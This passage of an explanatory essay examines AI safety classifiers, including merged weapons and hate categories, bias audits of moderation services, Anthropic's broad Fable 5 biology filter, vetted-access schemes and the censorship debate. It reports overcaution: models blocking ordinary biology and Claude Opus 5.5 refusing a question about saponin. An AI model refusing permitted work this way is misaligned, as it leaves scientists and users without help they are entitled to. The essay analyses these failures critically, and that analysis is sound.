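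ExpGuard's lead may overstate its value in practice. The researchers made its training and test examples in the same way, which gave it an advantage over the other filters. Specialists checked only the finance labels, and these specialists were study authors with banking experience. They agreed closely with the machines (0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were revising the machines' labels. Some labels are also debatable. One prompt labelled "harmful" asks how to make a risk-free profit from arbitrage betting, which exploits differences between bookmakers' odds. The researchers themselves note that this isn't always illegal.

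Repeating the exercise for weapons would be harder, because Wikipedia doesn't contain the secret or obscure knowledge required. A company would need specialists to write and check the examples, and would have to guard the finished collection.

### When weapons disappear into a broader category

A shortage of examples can also change what a classifier is able to report. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues set out to build filters small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts from public datasets, then trained the small models on the labelled prompts, a method called distillation.

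The researchers reduced the twelve MLCommons hazards to seven categories. They put weapons in a broader "physical harm" category with violent crime, partly because there was too little public data on weapons for a separate category, and they grouped hate speech with defamation. The models did fairly well on physical harm, where Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 77.5 and the best small models scored around 70. They did worse on hate and defamation, where Llama Guard 3 scored 51.3 and the best small models scored below 50.

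The 77.5 doesn't show how well the model detects requests for weapons. Suppose half the physical-harm prompts concern weapons, half concern assault, and a filter catches 75% overall. It might catch 75% of each kind, or every request about assault and only half of those about weapons. Because the two are merged, a developer also has to use the same threshold for nerve gas as for punching someone. Separating them would take new labels and retraining.

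*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model that keeps a weapons category, with 1,916 training examples. Offensive language alone has 6,981, and the four categories that the developers match to the MLCommons hate hazard have 10,886 in total. The developers match the weapons category to both "Indiscriminate Weapons" in the MLCommons list and "Guns & Illegal Weapons" in another list. A question about an unregistered pistol could therefore count as an example about weapons of mass destruction, and the separate category is of little use for detecting those if most of its examples are about other weapons.

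Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the models were limited more by the list of categories than by their size. Every model, from 4 million to 8 billion parameters, did badly on the category for harmful advice, and the models caught only about 14% of these prompts on the full benchmark. This isn't conclusive, because the small models had learned from the large one and could have inherited its weaknesses. But the category does look poorly defined. Advice on laundering money is both advice and a nonviolent crime, so a model could detect the harm and still assign the wrong label.

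The same problem could arise with weapons and hate. Of the 25,997 unsafe labels in the data that Cruz Filho and colleagues could use commercially, only 13 included two categories. Mo and colleagues used some of the same public datasets but let their labellers mark every category that applied, and 35.17% of their unsafe examples had more than one. Most of the difference probably comes from the labelling. Llama Guard 3 usually assigned only one category, so the small models trained on its labels had almost no examples labelled with two.

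### One model or several

Messages that cross categories are one of the better reasons to share a classifier. Suppose a user writes that the members of a religious group are vermin, then asks which industrial gases are heavier than air. The question by itself is ordinary school chemistry. A weapons filter trained only on technical requests might let the message through, and a hate filter might classify it as an ordinary insult. A classifier trained on both kinds of example could use the hatred as evidence about the purpose of the question.

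That ability can also produce false alarms. A historian who quotes a terrorist's manifesto and asks about the gas he used would send much the same signals. If offensive opinions make a weapons filter more likely to block any request, people who express them will also get fewer answers to harmless chemistry questions.

Sharing one classifier can save only a little time and money. Waibl and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard's largest version, running on rented hardware, took 0.19 seconds per prompt and cost about 13 cents per thousand prompts when it handled them one at a time. Handling many at once cut the cost to less than half a cent. One of the small classifiers from the distillation study took about 24 milliseconds on a desktop processor, so a developer could run two of them without users noticing. Maintenance is probably the larger expense, because a second filter needs its own tests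 and updates.

Mo and colleagues tested the alternative directly. In their system, RouteGuard, one model reads each conversation and decides which of five specialist classifiers should examine it. Physical harm and social risks have separate specialists, which roughly matches the split between weapons and hate. The researchers compared the system with single guard models that they had trained on the same data:

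| | Best single model | RouteGuard (largest version) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the right categories, familiar sources | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| Naming the right categories, new sources | 28.9 | 30.4 |
| Deciding safe or unsafe, familiar sources | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Deciding safe or unsafe, new sources | 84.8 | 87.1 |

The first two rows are F1 scores averaged over the categories, and the other two are percentages correct. Specialists made almost no difference on text from familiar sources and helped somewhat on text from new ones. On a measure that gives more weight to common categories, the gain on new sources was larger, from 46.4 to 53.0. Every system still did badly at identifying categories in unfamiliar text, so a developer who wants different consequences for hate and weapons can't fully trust the label.

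Splitting the work also creates a new way to fail, because no specialist checks a conversation that the first model classifies as harmless. When the researchers replaced the first model with simpler routing methods but kept the same specialists, the average category score on familiar sources fell from 71.0 to between 48.6 and 59.0, well below a single model's score.

The strongest practical argument for specialists is that developers can change one without retraining the others. Mo and colleagues added the five subjects one at a time. They left the earlier specialists unchanged and adjusted the router with a fifth of the overall data. This preserved performance on the old subjects better than repeatedly retraining a single model. A company could therefore tighten its weapons filter after a new jailbreak with less risk of changing what its hate filter allows.

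A developer can get many of the same benefits from one model that scores each category separately, as OpenAI's endpoint and the small classifiers in the distillation study do. If those small classifiers had an eighth score for weapons, a developer could set different thresholds for nerve gas and assault while running only one model. There aren't enough good examples of weapons requests to train that score.

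## Whom do the mistakes affect?

A low average error rate can hide a high rate for a small group. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that requests fell back to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. If 100 users had one session each and the filter interrupted only the four biologists among them, the average would be 4%, even though the rate for biologists was 100%.

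Hate-speech filters also tend to make more mistakes about people who write about a minority, or who use a word among friends that would be an insult from a stranger. Companies don't intend these mistakes, whereas Anthropic chose to block harmless biology questions as a safety margin.

### Swapping one group for another

A common way to test a speech filter for bias is to change only the group named in a sentence and compare the scores. If f is the filter's score, the difference for one pair of sentences might be

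d = f("My neighbour is a Muslim nurse") − f("My neighbour is a Christian nurse")

An unbiased filter would give a d close to 0. Near the threshold, even a small difference in scores can change the result. If the filter flags text that scores above 0.5, it will flag the text about the Muslim nurse at 0.52 but allow the text about the Christian nurse at 0.48.

David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, ran a test of this kind on OpenAI's moderation system in early 2023. For *The Unequal Treatment of Demographic Groups by ChatGPT/OpenAI Content Moderation System*, he combined negative adjectives with sentence templates to make thousands of hostile remarks about each group. The system flagged remarks about women as hateful more often than the same remarks about men, and remarks about liberals more often than the same remarks about conservatives.

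OpenAI's rules define hate by protected traits, which would explain some differences between groups but not Rozado's two results. Sex is a protected trait for men as well as women, and political opinion isn't protected. A more likely cause is the labelled examples used to train OpenAI's classifier. If most of the abuse in them targeted women, the classifier may have learned to associate the word "women" with abuse.

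Rozado's results predate OpenAI's current moderation model, which dates from September 2024. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) made similar swaps on several commercial services and found that sentences about most minorities got higher hate scores than the same sentences about the corresponding majorities. The differences were small for some groups and varied between services, and OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. The differences were larger on harmless sentences than on hateful ones, presumably because a hateful sentence contains so much other evidence that the name of the group adds little.

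When a filter flags harmless text, the people who wrote it are affected most. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services on text related to nine identity groups, using both short online posts and longer text of the kind people write with AI. The services wrongly flagged text about these groups more often than other text, and the reasons differed by group. They were more likely to flag writing about disability for self-harm or health reasons, and writing about religions other than Christianity as violent or hateful.

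A wrong flag for self-harm can matter a good deal to someone seeking support from a chatbot. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) points out that chatbot guardrails restrict talk of self-harm, trauma and abuse, which are ordinary subjects in therapy.

### Different filters, different verdicts

Systems from different companies also often disagree about the same sentence, according to *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025). The study tested seven systems, including OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective API, on more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with the name of a group and a phrase about it.

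The filters agreed more closely about groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation than about those defined by education, social class or personal interests. This is roughly what one would expect if the companies share a core list of protected traits and differ about the rest, so part of the disagreement may come from different rules rather than from errors. A user blocked in one app but not in another can't tell whether the cause was a different rule or an error.

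The systems also differed on sentences that contain a slur but are otherwise neutral or positive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation tool from the French company Mistral tended to treat the slur as harmful regardless of context, while other systems gave context more weight.

Most tests use sentences that people wrote or researchers assembled from templates, but an output classifier has to classify text from a language model. *HateBench* (2025) found that hate-speech detectors could perform differently on human-written and AI-written text about the same group. They were also worse at detecting hate speech from newer language models, which have a larger vocabulary. Some training collections contained no hate speech about refugees, and a detector trained on them may well let such abuse through, putting refugees at risk.

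### Reclaimed slurs

Some of the apparent bias against minorities comes from a narrower problem with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves with pride or affection. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four recent language models as hate-speech classifiers on HateCheck, a standard set of short test sentences. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences a classifier catches and the share of harmless ones it lets through.

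The classifiers flagged harmless sentences about some groups more often than about others. When the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group named, most of this gap disappeared. The gap had come largely from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of its groups.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. A test has 100 harmless sentences about each of two groups, and ten of the sentences about the first group contain reclaimed slurs. The filter wrongly flags eight of those ten and about 2% of all the other sentences. It therefore makes about ten mistakes on the first group and two on the second. It looks five times as biased against the first group, although it treats ordinary mentions of both groups alike. Training it to ignore the names of groups would barely help, because most of its mistakes on the first group involve slurs.

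Even people find it hard to judge whether a reclaimed slur is hostile. The filter usually has only the text, and the same sentence may be friendly from one speaker and hostile from another. Members of the group may also disagree about whether a use is acceptable. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, argue that automated moderation fails to capture the range of attitudes within communities towards reclaimed words. A company could ask members of each group to label its examples and still have no single right answer to train on.

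High overall accuracy can also hide abuse that a classifier misses. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* gives the example of a classifier that needs stronger evidence to flag abuse of women than to flag the same abuse of a religious or racial group. Anyone who used its output to compare how much abuse each group receives would underestimate the abuse of women.

### Is there a political slant?

The evidence on political slant is thinner and mixed. Rozado's test suggests that OpenAI's 2023 filter protected liberals more readily than conservatives. *Lost in Moderation* found OpenAI's later service the least biased of those it tested, but it compared identity groups rather than political parties. The much more recent *Same Sentence, Different Construct* also concerns identity groups, so neither audit shows whether the filters now in use favour a party.

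The same flaw in a filter can prompt complaints from people on opposite sides of politics. Suppose the filter blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and the name of a minority adds 0.1 to the score. A harmless remark about the minority that should score 0.45 scores 0.55, so the filter blocks it, and members of the minority reasonably complain that it silences them. The filter also blocks a mild insult about the minority that should score 0.45, but allows the same insult about the majority, so people in the majority can reasonably complain that it is biased against them.

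Other mistakes seem to reflect caution about politics in general more than a slant to the left or right. The harmless Taiwanese messages that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged, for example, included many general discussions of public figures.

Tests of a chatbot's own answers can't show whom a filter's mistakes affect. If a chatbot praises one politician and declines to praise another, the cause may be its training, in which case an even-handed filter would not change the result.

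### Almost all of biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and said it expected this to frustrate legitimate users, so no audit is needed to find out whom the biology filter affects. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Anthropic had promoted the model's abilities in drug discovery, and that AI researchers objected when they learned that it rerouted questions about biological and chemical research. Members of the public who bought access to a model known for its biology would therefore usually have their biology questions answered by an older one.

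The filter also affected ordinary users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes harmless requests that set off the safeguards and sessions that stopped mid-task. The over-blocking became a running joke. Even after Anthropic loosened the filter, one user complained that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Anthropic gave two reasons for such a broad filter. The first was that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and, in the company's assessment, could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon. The second was that beneficial biology is hard to distinguish from dangerous biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it targets. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with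 either could look alarming out of context, and Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers exploit this similarity by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research.

The company estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and lawyers who don't ask about viruses. Releasing it with the broad filter gave those users the model immediately. Biologists were the most disadvantaged, because they got an older model's answers instead.

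### The August retraining

Anthropic narrowed the filter in August 2026 by retraining it under a rewritten constitution that described harmless uses in detail. A rule that allows "biology education", for example, gives the model that writes the training examples little to work with. A rule that separately allows a patient to ask about a blood test, a student to ask how a virus enters a cell and a nurse to ask about a dose leads to a more varied set of harmless examples. (These rules are invented, but they show the kind of detail that helps.)

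| Request | At launch | After the August update |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a lab result or a symptom | Usually an older model | Usually Fable 5 |
| Learning biology for a course | Usually an older model | Usually Fable 5 |
| Clinical questions from health professionals | Usually an older model | Fable 5 more often |
| Virology, toxicology and molecular design | An older model | Still an older model, Opus 5 |
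| Professional research and drug development | An older model | Still an older model, Opus 5 |

A filter may already wrongly flag a gardener who asks whether a castor-oil plant could poison her dog, because her everyday health question is also about toxicology.

Anthropic measured a cut of about 85% in biology fallbacks, so about 850 of every 1,000 requests that would have set off the launch classifier no longer did. If the new classifier catches dangerous requests as well as the old one did, Anthropic had no lasting reason to block most of the biology requests it blocked at launch.

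Anthropic later described the 85% figure more narrowly. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it applies to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, while requests related to research and development still go to Opus. The average user could therefore see a large improvement while a protein designer sees none.

Neither announcement gives a rate of missed harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but that would be true even if the classifier used to catch 99 of 100 harmful requests and now catches 95, missing five times as many. OpenAI does publish a miss rate for its biology monitors.

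The missing number matters because a company can reduce false alarms in two ways. It can train the classifier to better distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones, or it can raise the threshold for flagging a request and accept more misses. An 85% drop in fallbacks would look the same to users either way. Anthropic says it improved the classifier, and the rewritten rules and retraining make that plausible.

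Pre-launch tests can't settle this question. According to eWeek, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. But they tested the broad classifier used at launch, and a search for universal jailbreaks doesn't measure how many individual dangerous requests get through.

### One question about soap

Stricter filters have also reached Anthropic's less capable models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, September 2026) described how Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a laboratory method used in clinical metagenomics, which looks for the cause of an infection by sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample. Most of that material is human, so a laboratory may remove it first. Saponin, a soap-like plant substance, breaks open the human cells, and the enzyme DNase then digests the DNA that spills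 out.

Quick, a molecular biologist, wanted to know how saponin acts on human cell membranes and why the method works best with a lot of salt. He and Constantinides gave the task to two Claude models and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All of the models had tools for searching for papers and reading them. Quick graded the reports. The table gives the best result for each model:

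| Model | Grade | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 85% | $0.99 | 27 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85% | $0.05 | 3 minutes 27 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | $2.15 | 7 minutes 22 seconds |
| GLM 5.3 | 75% | $0.36 | 4 minutes 34 seconds |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 70% | $0.07 | 14 minutes 7 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | $0.02 | – |

Opus 5.5 refused a request about soap on biosecurity grounds, and Constantinides and Quick wondered in their table whether soap was "more dangerous than previously thought". According to the notice that came with the refusal, the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. The refusal cost half as much as DeepSeek's cheapest complete answer.

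This single prompt can't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses biology questions, and it is a poor basis for ranking the models. Both grades of 85% came from the "max" effort setting, while the Claude models ran at "high". DeepSeek's grade fell from 85% to 60% at a lower setting. Among the models that answered at "high", Opus 5 tied for the best grade.

Constantinides also describes erratic behaviour over a longer period. In a single week, Opus refused test prompts about the structure of DNA and about k-mers (short stretches of a genetic sequence), yet freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Unpredictable refusals may be worse for a working scientist than a consistent ban, because they can ruin a long task halfway through, while a scientist who knows that a subject is off limits can choose another tool at the start.

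If an open-weight model answers a question well, another model's refusal gives little protection, because an attacker can use the open model. Honest users have the inconvenience of switching. But this applies only to questions that open models can answer. Anthropic built its filters for abilities that other available tools lack, and a summary of published work on saponin doesn't test those abilities.

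### Access for verified scientists

The companies accommodate professional biologists mainly by loosening the filters for people they have checked. Since 2025, Anthropic has exempted some users from its weapons classifiers after manually reviewing whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with Anthropic's policies and how well they protected their information. Security matters because someone who stole a scientist's password would get the same access as the scientist.

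Fable 5's launch made the need more urgent. Anthropic also released the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, as Mythos 5, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described a small group of users made up of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Late that August, Anthropic was still restricting biologists and chemists to its Opus models, although it had enrolled the first participants in its new Life Sciences Verification Program.

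OpenAI has several schemes of its own:

| Scheme | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals, subject to vetting | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's mainline models for legitimate biological work |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind preview | Eligible institutions | A specialised model for life-science research |
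| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |

Verified scientists in Anthropic's programme get safeguards designed for professional research, and the company's other safeguards stay in place. By default, Anthropic also keeps data from the Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse, so these scientists give up some privacy in return for access.

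OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants about their organisation and what they plan to do. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request access* says that staff review each submission and that the organisation must be doing legitimate scientific research.

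The benefits of access can be large. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to particular targets, an early step in making many drugs. Outside laboratories tested designs for twelve targets and found that nearly half worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical. A drug company with access could test far fewer failed designs than a competitor without it.

For this kind of work, the safeguards may matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a later protein-design test on which Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and the more widely available Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. On a broader test of scientific research, the publicly available Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. By that measure the filters hinder science as a whole very little, but a general average is weak evidence of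 how they affect a virologist's work.

The obvious objection is that these schemes favour established institutions. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) asked whether GPT-Rosalind would help the research institutions that need it most or mainly the drug companies that can already afford decade-long projects. When OpenAI launched it, the customers it named included Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit. Companies of that size routinely have service agreements and formal biosafety processes. A two-person start-up may have neither, and a retired scientist working alone won't have either.

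Nationality has been another barrier. Anthropic developed its programme in partnership with the US government, and when it released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it. The company said it was working with the government to admit more organisations in the US and elsewhere. A public-health laboratory in Nigeria would have had to wait, even if it had an excellent reason to use the model.

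The schemes have become somewhat more open. In June, OpenAI extended the GPT-Rosalind preview to eligible organisations worldwide. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, reported that those without a corporate account could use a workspace managed by OpenAI. Anthropic now invites life-science researchers to apply for Mythos 5.2. Its list price is $8 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for the public Fable 5.1, so many small laboratories would find approval a bigger obstacle than price.

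A company has sensible reasons to prefer applicants from institutions, because it can check that a laboratory exists, that someone supervises its work and that there is somebody to call if an account is used strangely. But credentials are an imperfect guide to intent. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would presumably have passed most of these checks. Monitoring accounts after approval therefore matters as much as approving them.

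Verification would be much harder to use for mistakes about speech. A company can confirm that an applicant works on vaccines, but it could hardly ask a gay novelist to prove he is gay before letting him write a character who uses a reclaimed slur. The check would be intrusive, and a straight novelist might need the same line of dialogue. For speech, the company has to fix the filter for everyone, by writing rules that allow the word in such contexts and training the filter on examples.

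## What is the censorship charge, and who makes it?

An investor who dislikes rules on hate speech and a chip designer who gets a deliberately bad answer may both complain of censorship, but a company could satisfy one of them without doing anything for the other. People who call AI safety censorship make at least four claims, often several at once:

| Claim | Who makes it | What they object to |
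|---|---|---|
| AI safety is social-media moderation under a new name | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist | Rules on hate speech and misinformation |
| National security is a pretext for controlling speech | Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, and House Republicans | Government influence over AI companies |
| A filter built for weapons can later block opinions | Andreessen and conservative commentators | The filtering machinery itself |
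| Companies decide in secret who may know what | Programmers and AI researchers | Safeguards that users can't see |

### Moderation under a new name

Andreessen helped create Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded a16z, a large venture-capital firm. In June 2023 he published a long defence of AI on the firm's website. In it he discusses five fears about AI, including that its harmful output will ruin society. He sums up this fear as "If the murder robots don't get us, the hate speech and misinformation will."

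Andreessen bases his argument on social media, where governments and activists pressed the networks to remove content and the networks' "trust and safety" departments decided what should go. Once a network had a procedure for removing the very worst posts, he argues, agencies and pressure groups kept demanding that it remove more. He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability". He thinks the same concerns then moved to AI, where people call the work "alignment" with human values, and he asks whose values those are. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so he thinks the rules about what it may write will matter far more than the rules about posts did.

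By December 2024 Andreessen was blunter. UnHerd (2024) quotes him telling the journalist Bari Weiss that AI had been a "censorship machine" from the beginning. He said that social networks had taken a decade to become one, and that AI companies decided to build theirs up front. He said that large groups of employees write the policies down and encode them, so most of what users experience is intentional. He called political control of AI a thousand times more dangerous than control of social media, "maybe a million times". The summary of The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* includes only the "million times" figure.

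Much of this history is right. Companies had filters for hate and harassment years before they had classifiers for weapons, the MLCommons list includes both libel and anthrax, and one team at Anthropic handles both election rules and nerve agents. Andreessen's account of the word "alignment" is less reliable. Researchers who feared losing control of powerful AI used the word well before 2023 to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

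Andreessen's examples are also weak. Gordon (2023), in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*, pointed out that his essay gave no specific case of AI censorship. In the 2024 interview, Andreessen cited the black George Washington that Google's Gemini had drawn earlier that year. Google explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. It tuned the generator deliberately but apparently didn't intend the absurd pictures. Because the fault lay in that tuning, a company that separated its hate and weapons filters could still produce the same picture.

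The 2023 essay also treats weapons differently from speech. Andreessen accepts that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He writes that making a bioweapon is already a crime and that the authorities should prevent such crimes when they can, partly by using AI for defence. He doesn't discuss chatbot filters, but blocking instructions for making a nerve agent is a plausible way to prevent a crime. He also concedes that "there is no absolutist free speech position", since every country bans some content.

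Four months later, Andreessen had dropped these distinctions. In a manifesto quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he listed "existential risk", sustainability, "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names for a single "mass demoralization campaign" against technology.

Defenders of moderation reply that hate-speech rules protect people from harm that is happening now, an argument that doesn't depend on believing in a future catastrophe. The AI-ethics researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that language models learn stereotypes and abuse from the web and repeat them. Members of the targeted groups then have to read the abuse, and other readers may absorb the prejudice and pass it on.

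The same researchers also criticised crude filtering. Developers of one large collection of training text had removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", mostly about sex. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that this would remove pages written by and for gay and transgender people, including pages that reclaim slurs. So a person can favour rules on hate speech and still agree with critics that a particular filter silences harmless speech.

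Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) blames the retreat from moderation for real suffering. Its main example is X, where hundreds of posts an hour advertised child sexual abuse material after the company stopped using an outside vendor to detect it. That terrible failure doesn't answer Andreessen, who accepts that platforms should block such material. Meta is a more relevant case because it rewrote its rules to allow some hateful speech about women, immigrants and transgender people, but the article doesn't measure the harm that followed.

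Platformer had also waited more than half a year for a leader in the field to defend the work in public, but none did. Charlotte Willner, who runs the profession's trade association, explained that "nobody is supposed to see you". Workers gave good reasons for keeping quiet, including threats to their safety. But it is hard for the industry to persuade people that its decisions are fair when it makes them out of sight.

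For AI, the harm argument is strongest when the text reaches the people it attacks. A racist joke that a user gets from a chatbot and shares with nobody can hurt few people, but if he asks for five hundred different racist leaflets, the chatbot saves him most of the work of a campaign. An output classifier checks only one reply at a time and usually can't determine where the text will go.

### Security as a pretext

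On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

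He gave no example, but there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which in 2024 published a list of twelve risks from generative AI. The list included hateful content, "information integrity" (which covers misinformation), and information about CBRN weapons. The guidance was voluntary, but a reader who already distrusted the government could think that listing speech alongside weapons made rules on speech seem more legitimate.

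Outsiders also find it hard to check claims about security. If the government agency that helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier had asked for too much, few outsiders could have known.

In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author said he had relied on unclassified sources, and lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped defend the article. The weapon was as dangerous as the government had said, but the ban did not keep the information secret. A newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case six months after it began.

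The best reply to Lutnick is in his own announcement. The renamed centre is to lead tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Carvao (2025) found the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promises both to hold AI to national security standards and to stop such standards from limiting innovators. The contradiction mostly goes away if he objected only to the speech rules. He would then have kept the weapons work and dropped what he considered censorship, which is close to the separation some safety advocates want.

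The old institute had been doing much the same weapons work. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and checked how well its safeguards held. Those tests measure what a model can help somebody do, and the model's politics would not change the results. The Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) has since complained that the renamed centre stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

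House Republicans make a more specific accusation. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Adobe. According to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, he asked for all their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content. The committee wanted to learn "how and to what extent" officials had coerced or colluded with AI companies, which presupposes that they had.

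If true, this claim comes the closest of the four to censorship in the legal sense, and internal emails could prove it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. An official who threatened an AI company until it blocked criticism of a vaccine would violate the Constitution, even though the company ran the filter.

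The inquiry later turned to foreign governments, and in November 2025 Jordan subpoenaed OpenAI about its dealings with them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025), he was concerned that rules against disinformation and harmful content in the European Union, the UK and Brazil could limit what Americans can say. This worry is reasonable, because a company may find it cheaper to apply the strictest country's rules everywhere. By March 2026 the committee was pressing ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, for their communications with foreign regulators. It had already received thousands of documents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). But the volume of documents shows only that companies and regulators were in contact, which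 European law requires.

Jordan's critics say that he does what he accuses others of doing. According to the full headline of Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025), he did so in a letter about why caving to government pressure is wrong. Platformer blames his hearings for chilling speech at the platforms and in universities. A subpoena from a committee chairman is government pressure, whatever its purpose. Jordan will soon lose the power to issue subpoenas, because Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

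A more general reply is that instructions for a weapon differ from opinions, a distinction US law partly supports. The government can punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. But since 1999 it has been a federal crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that it be used in a violent crime. The ACLU, which defended the right of neo-Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois, accepts that the First Amendment doesn't protect incitement or true threats.

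These limits are much narrower than a typical weapons filter. The 1999 law depends on what the teacher intends or knows, and a chatbot usually can't tell who is asking. Most of the virology that Fable blocks would be legal to print in a textbook. So the filters do suppress some lawful speech, if a chatbot's answers count as speech. Defenders have to argue that the rare dangerous request is harmful enough to justify this, and that argument doesn't apply to insults.

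### From weapons to opinions

Many people who accept blocking nerve-gas recipes worry about what the filter will block next. Dossier's polemic *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* calls safety a "smokescreen for political censorship". It predicts that a future progressive government would let companies widen their definition of harmful content until it covered doubts about climate policy or elections. It says this would happen gradually, through small adjustments to training data and safety rules that the public never sees.

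Most of the article's evidence is about how chatbots answer questions. Its main example is a question about whether the chatbot would misgender the former athlete Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The answer depends mainly on the model's training, so it is weak evidence about the model's filters, but the prediction doesn't depend on this example.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh described the mechanism more carefully in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). One step can make the next cheaper. A city that puts up cameras to deter muggers might never have paid for a system to track its residents' faces, but once the cameras are there, it only has to buy the software. In symbols, somebody who values a political filter at V, when it would cost C to build from nothing and existing equipment covers S of the cost, will build it if

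V > C − S

Suppose a political filter is worth 6 to a company that wants to please a government, but would cost 10 to build from scratch. The company won't build it. If work on a weapons filter has already covered 7 of that cost, the political filter costs only 3 more, so the company will build it even though nobody's political views have changed.

How large S is depends on the design of the filter:

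| Existing filter | What someone would have to change to block criticism of a government |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The policy text sent with each request |
| Llama Guard 4 | The list of categories in the prompt, with no guarantee that the model applies a new one well |
| An activation probe | The training examples, and one small set of weights |
| Anthropic's biology classifier | The written rules, the examples generated from them, and the classifier's weights |

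Adapting gpt-oss-safeguard to detect criticism of a government could take an afternoon. It would probably work, since such criticism should be easier to recognise than most dangerous science.

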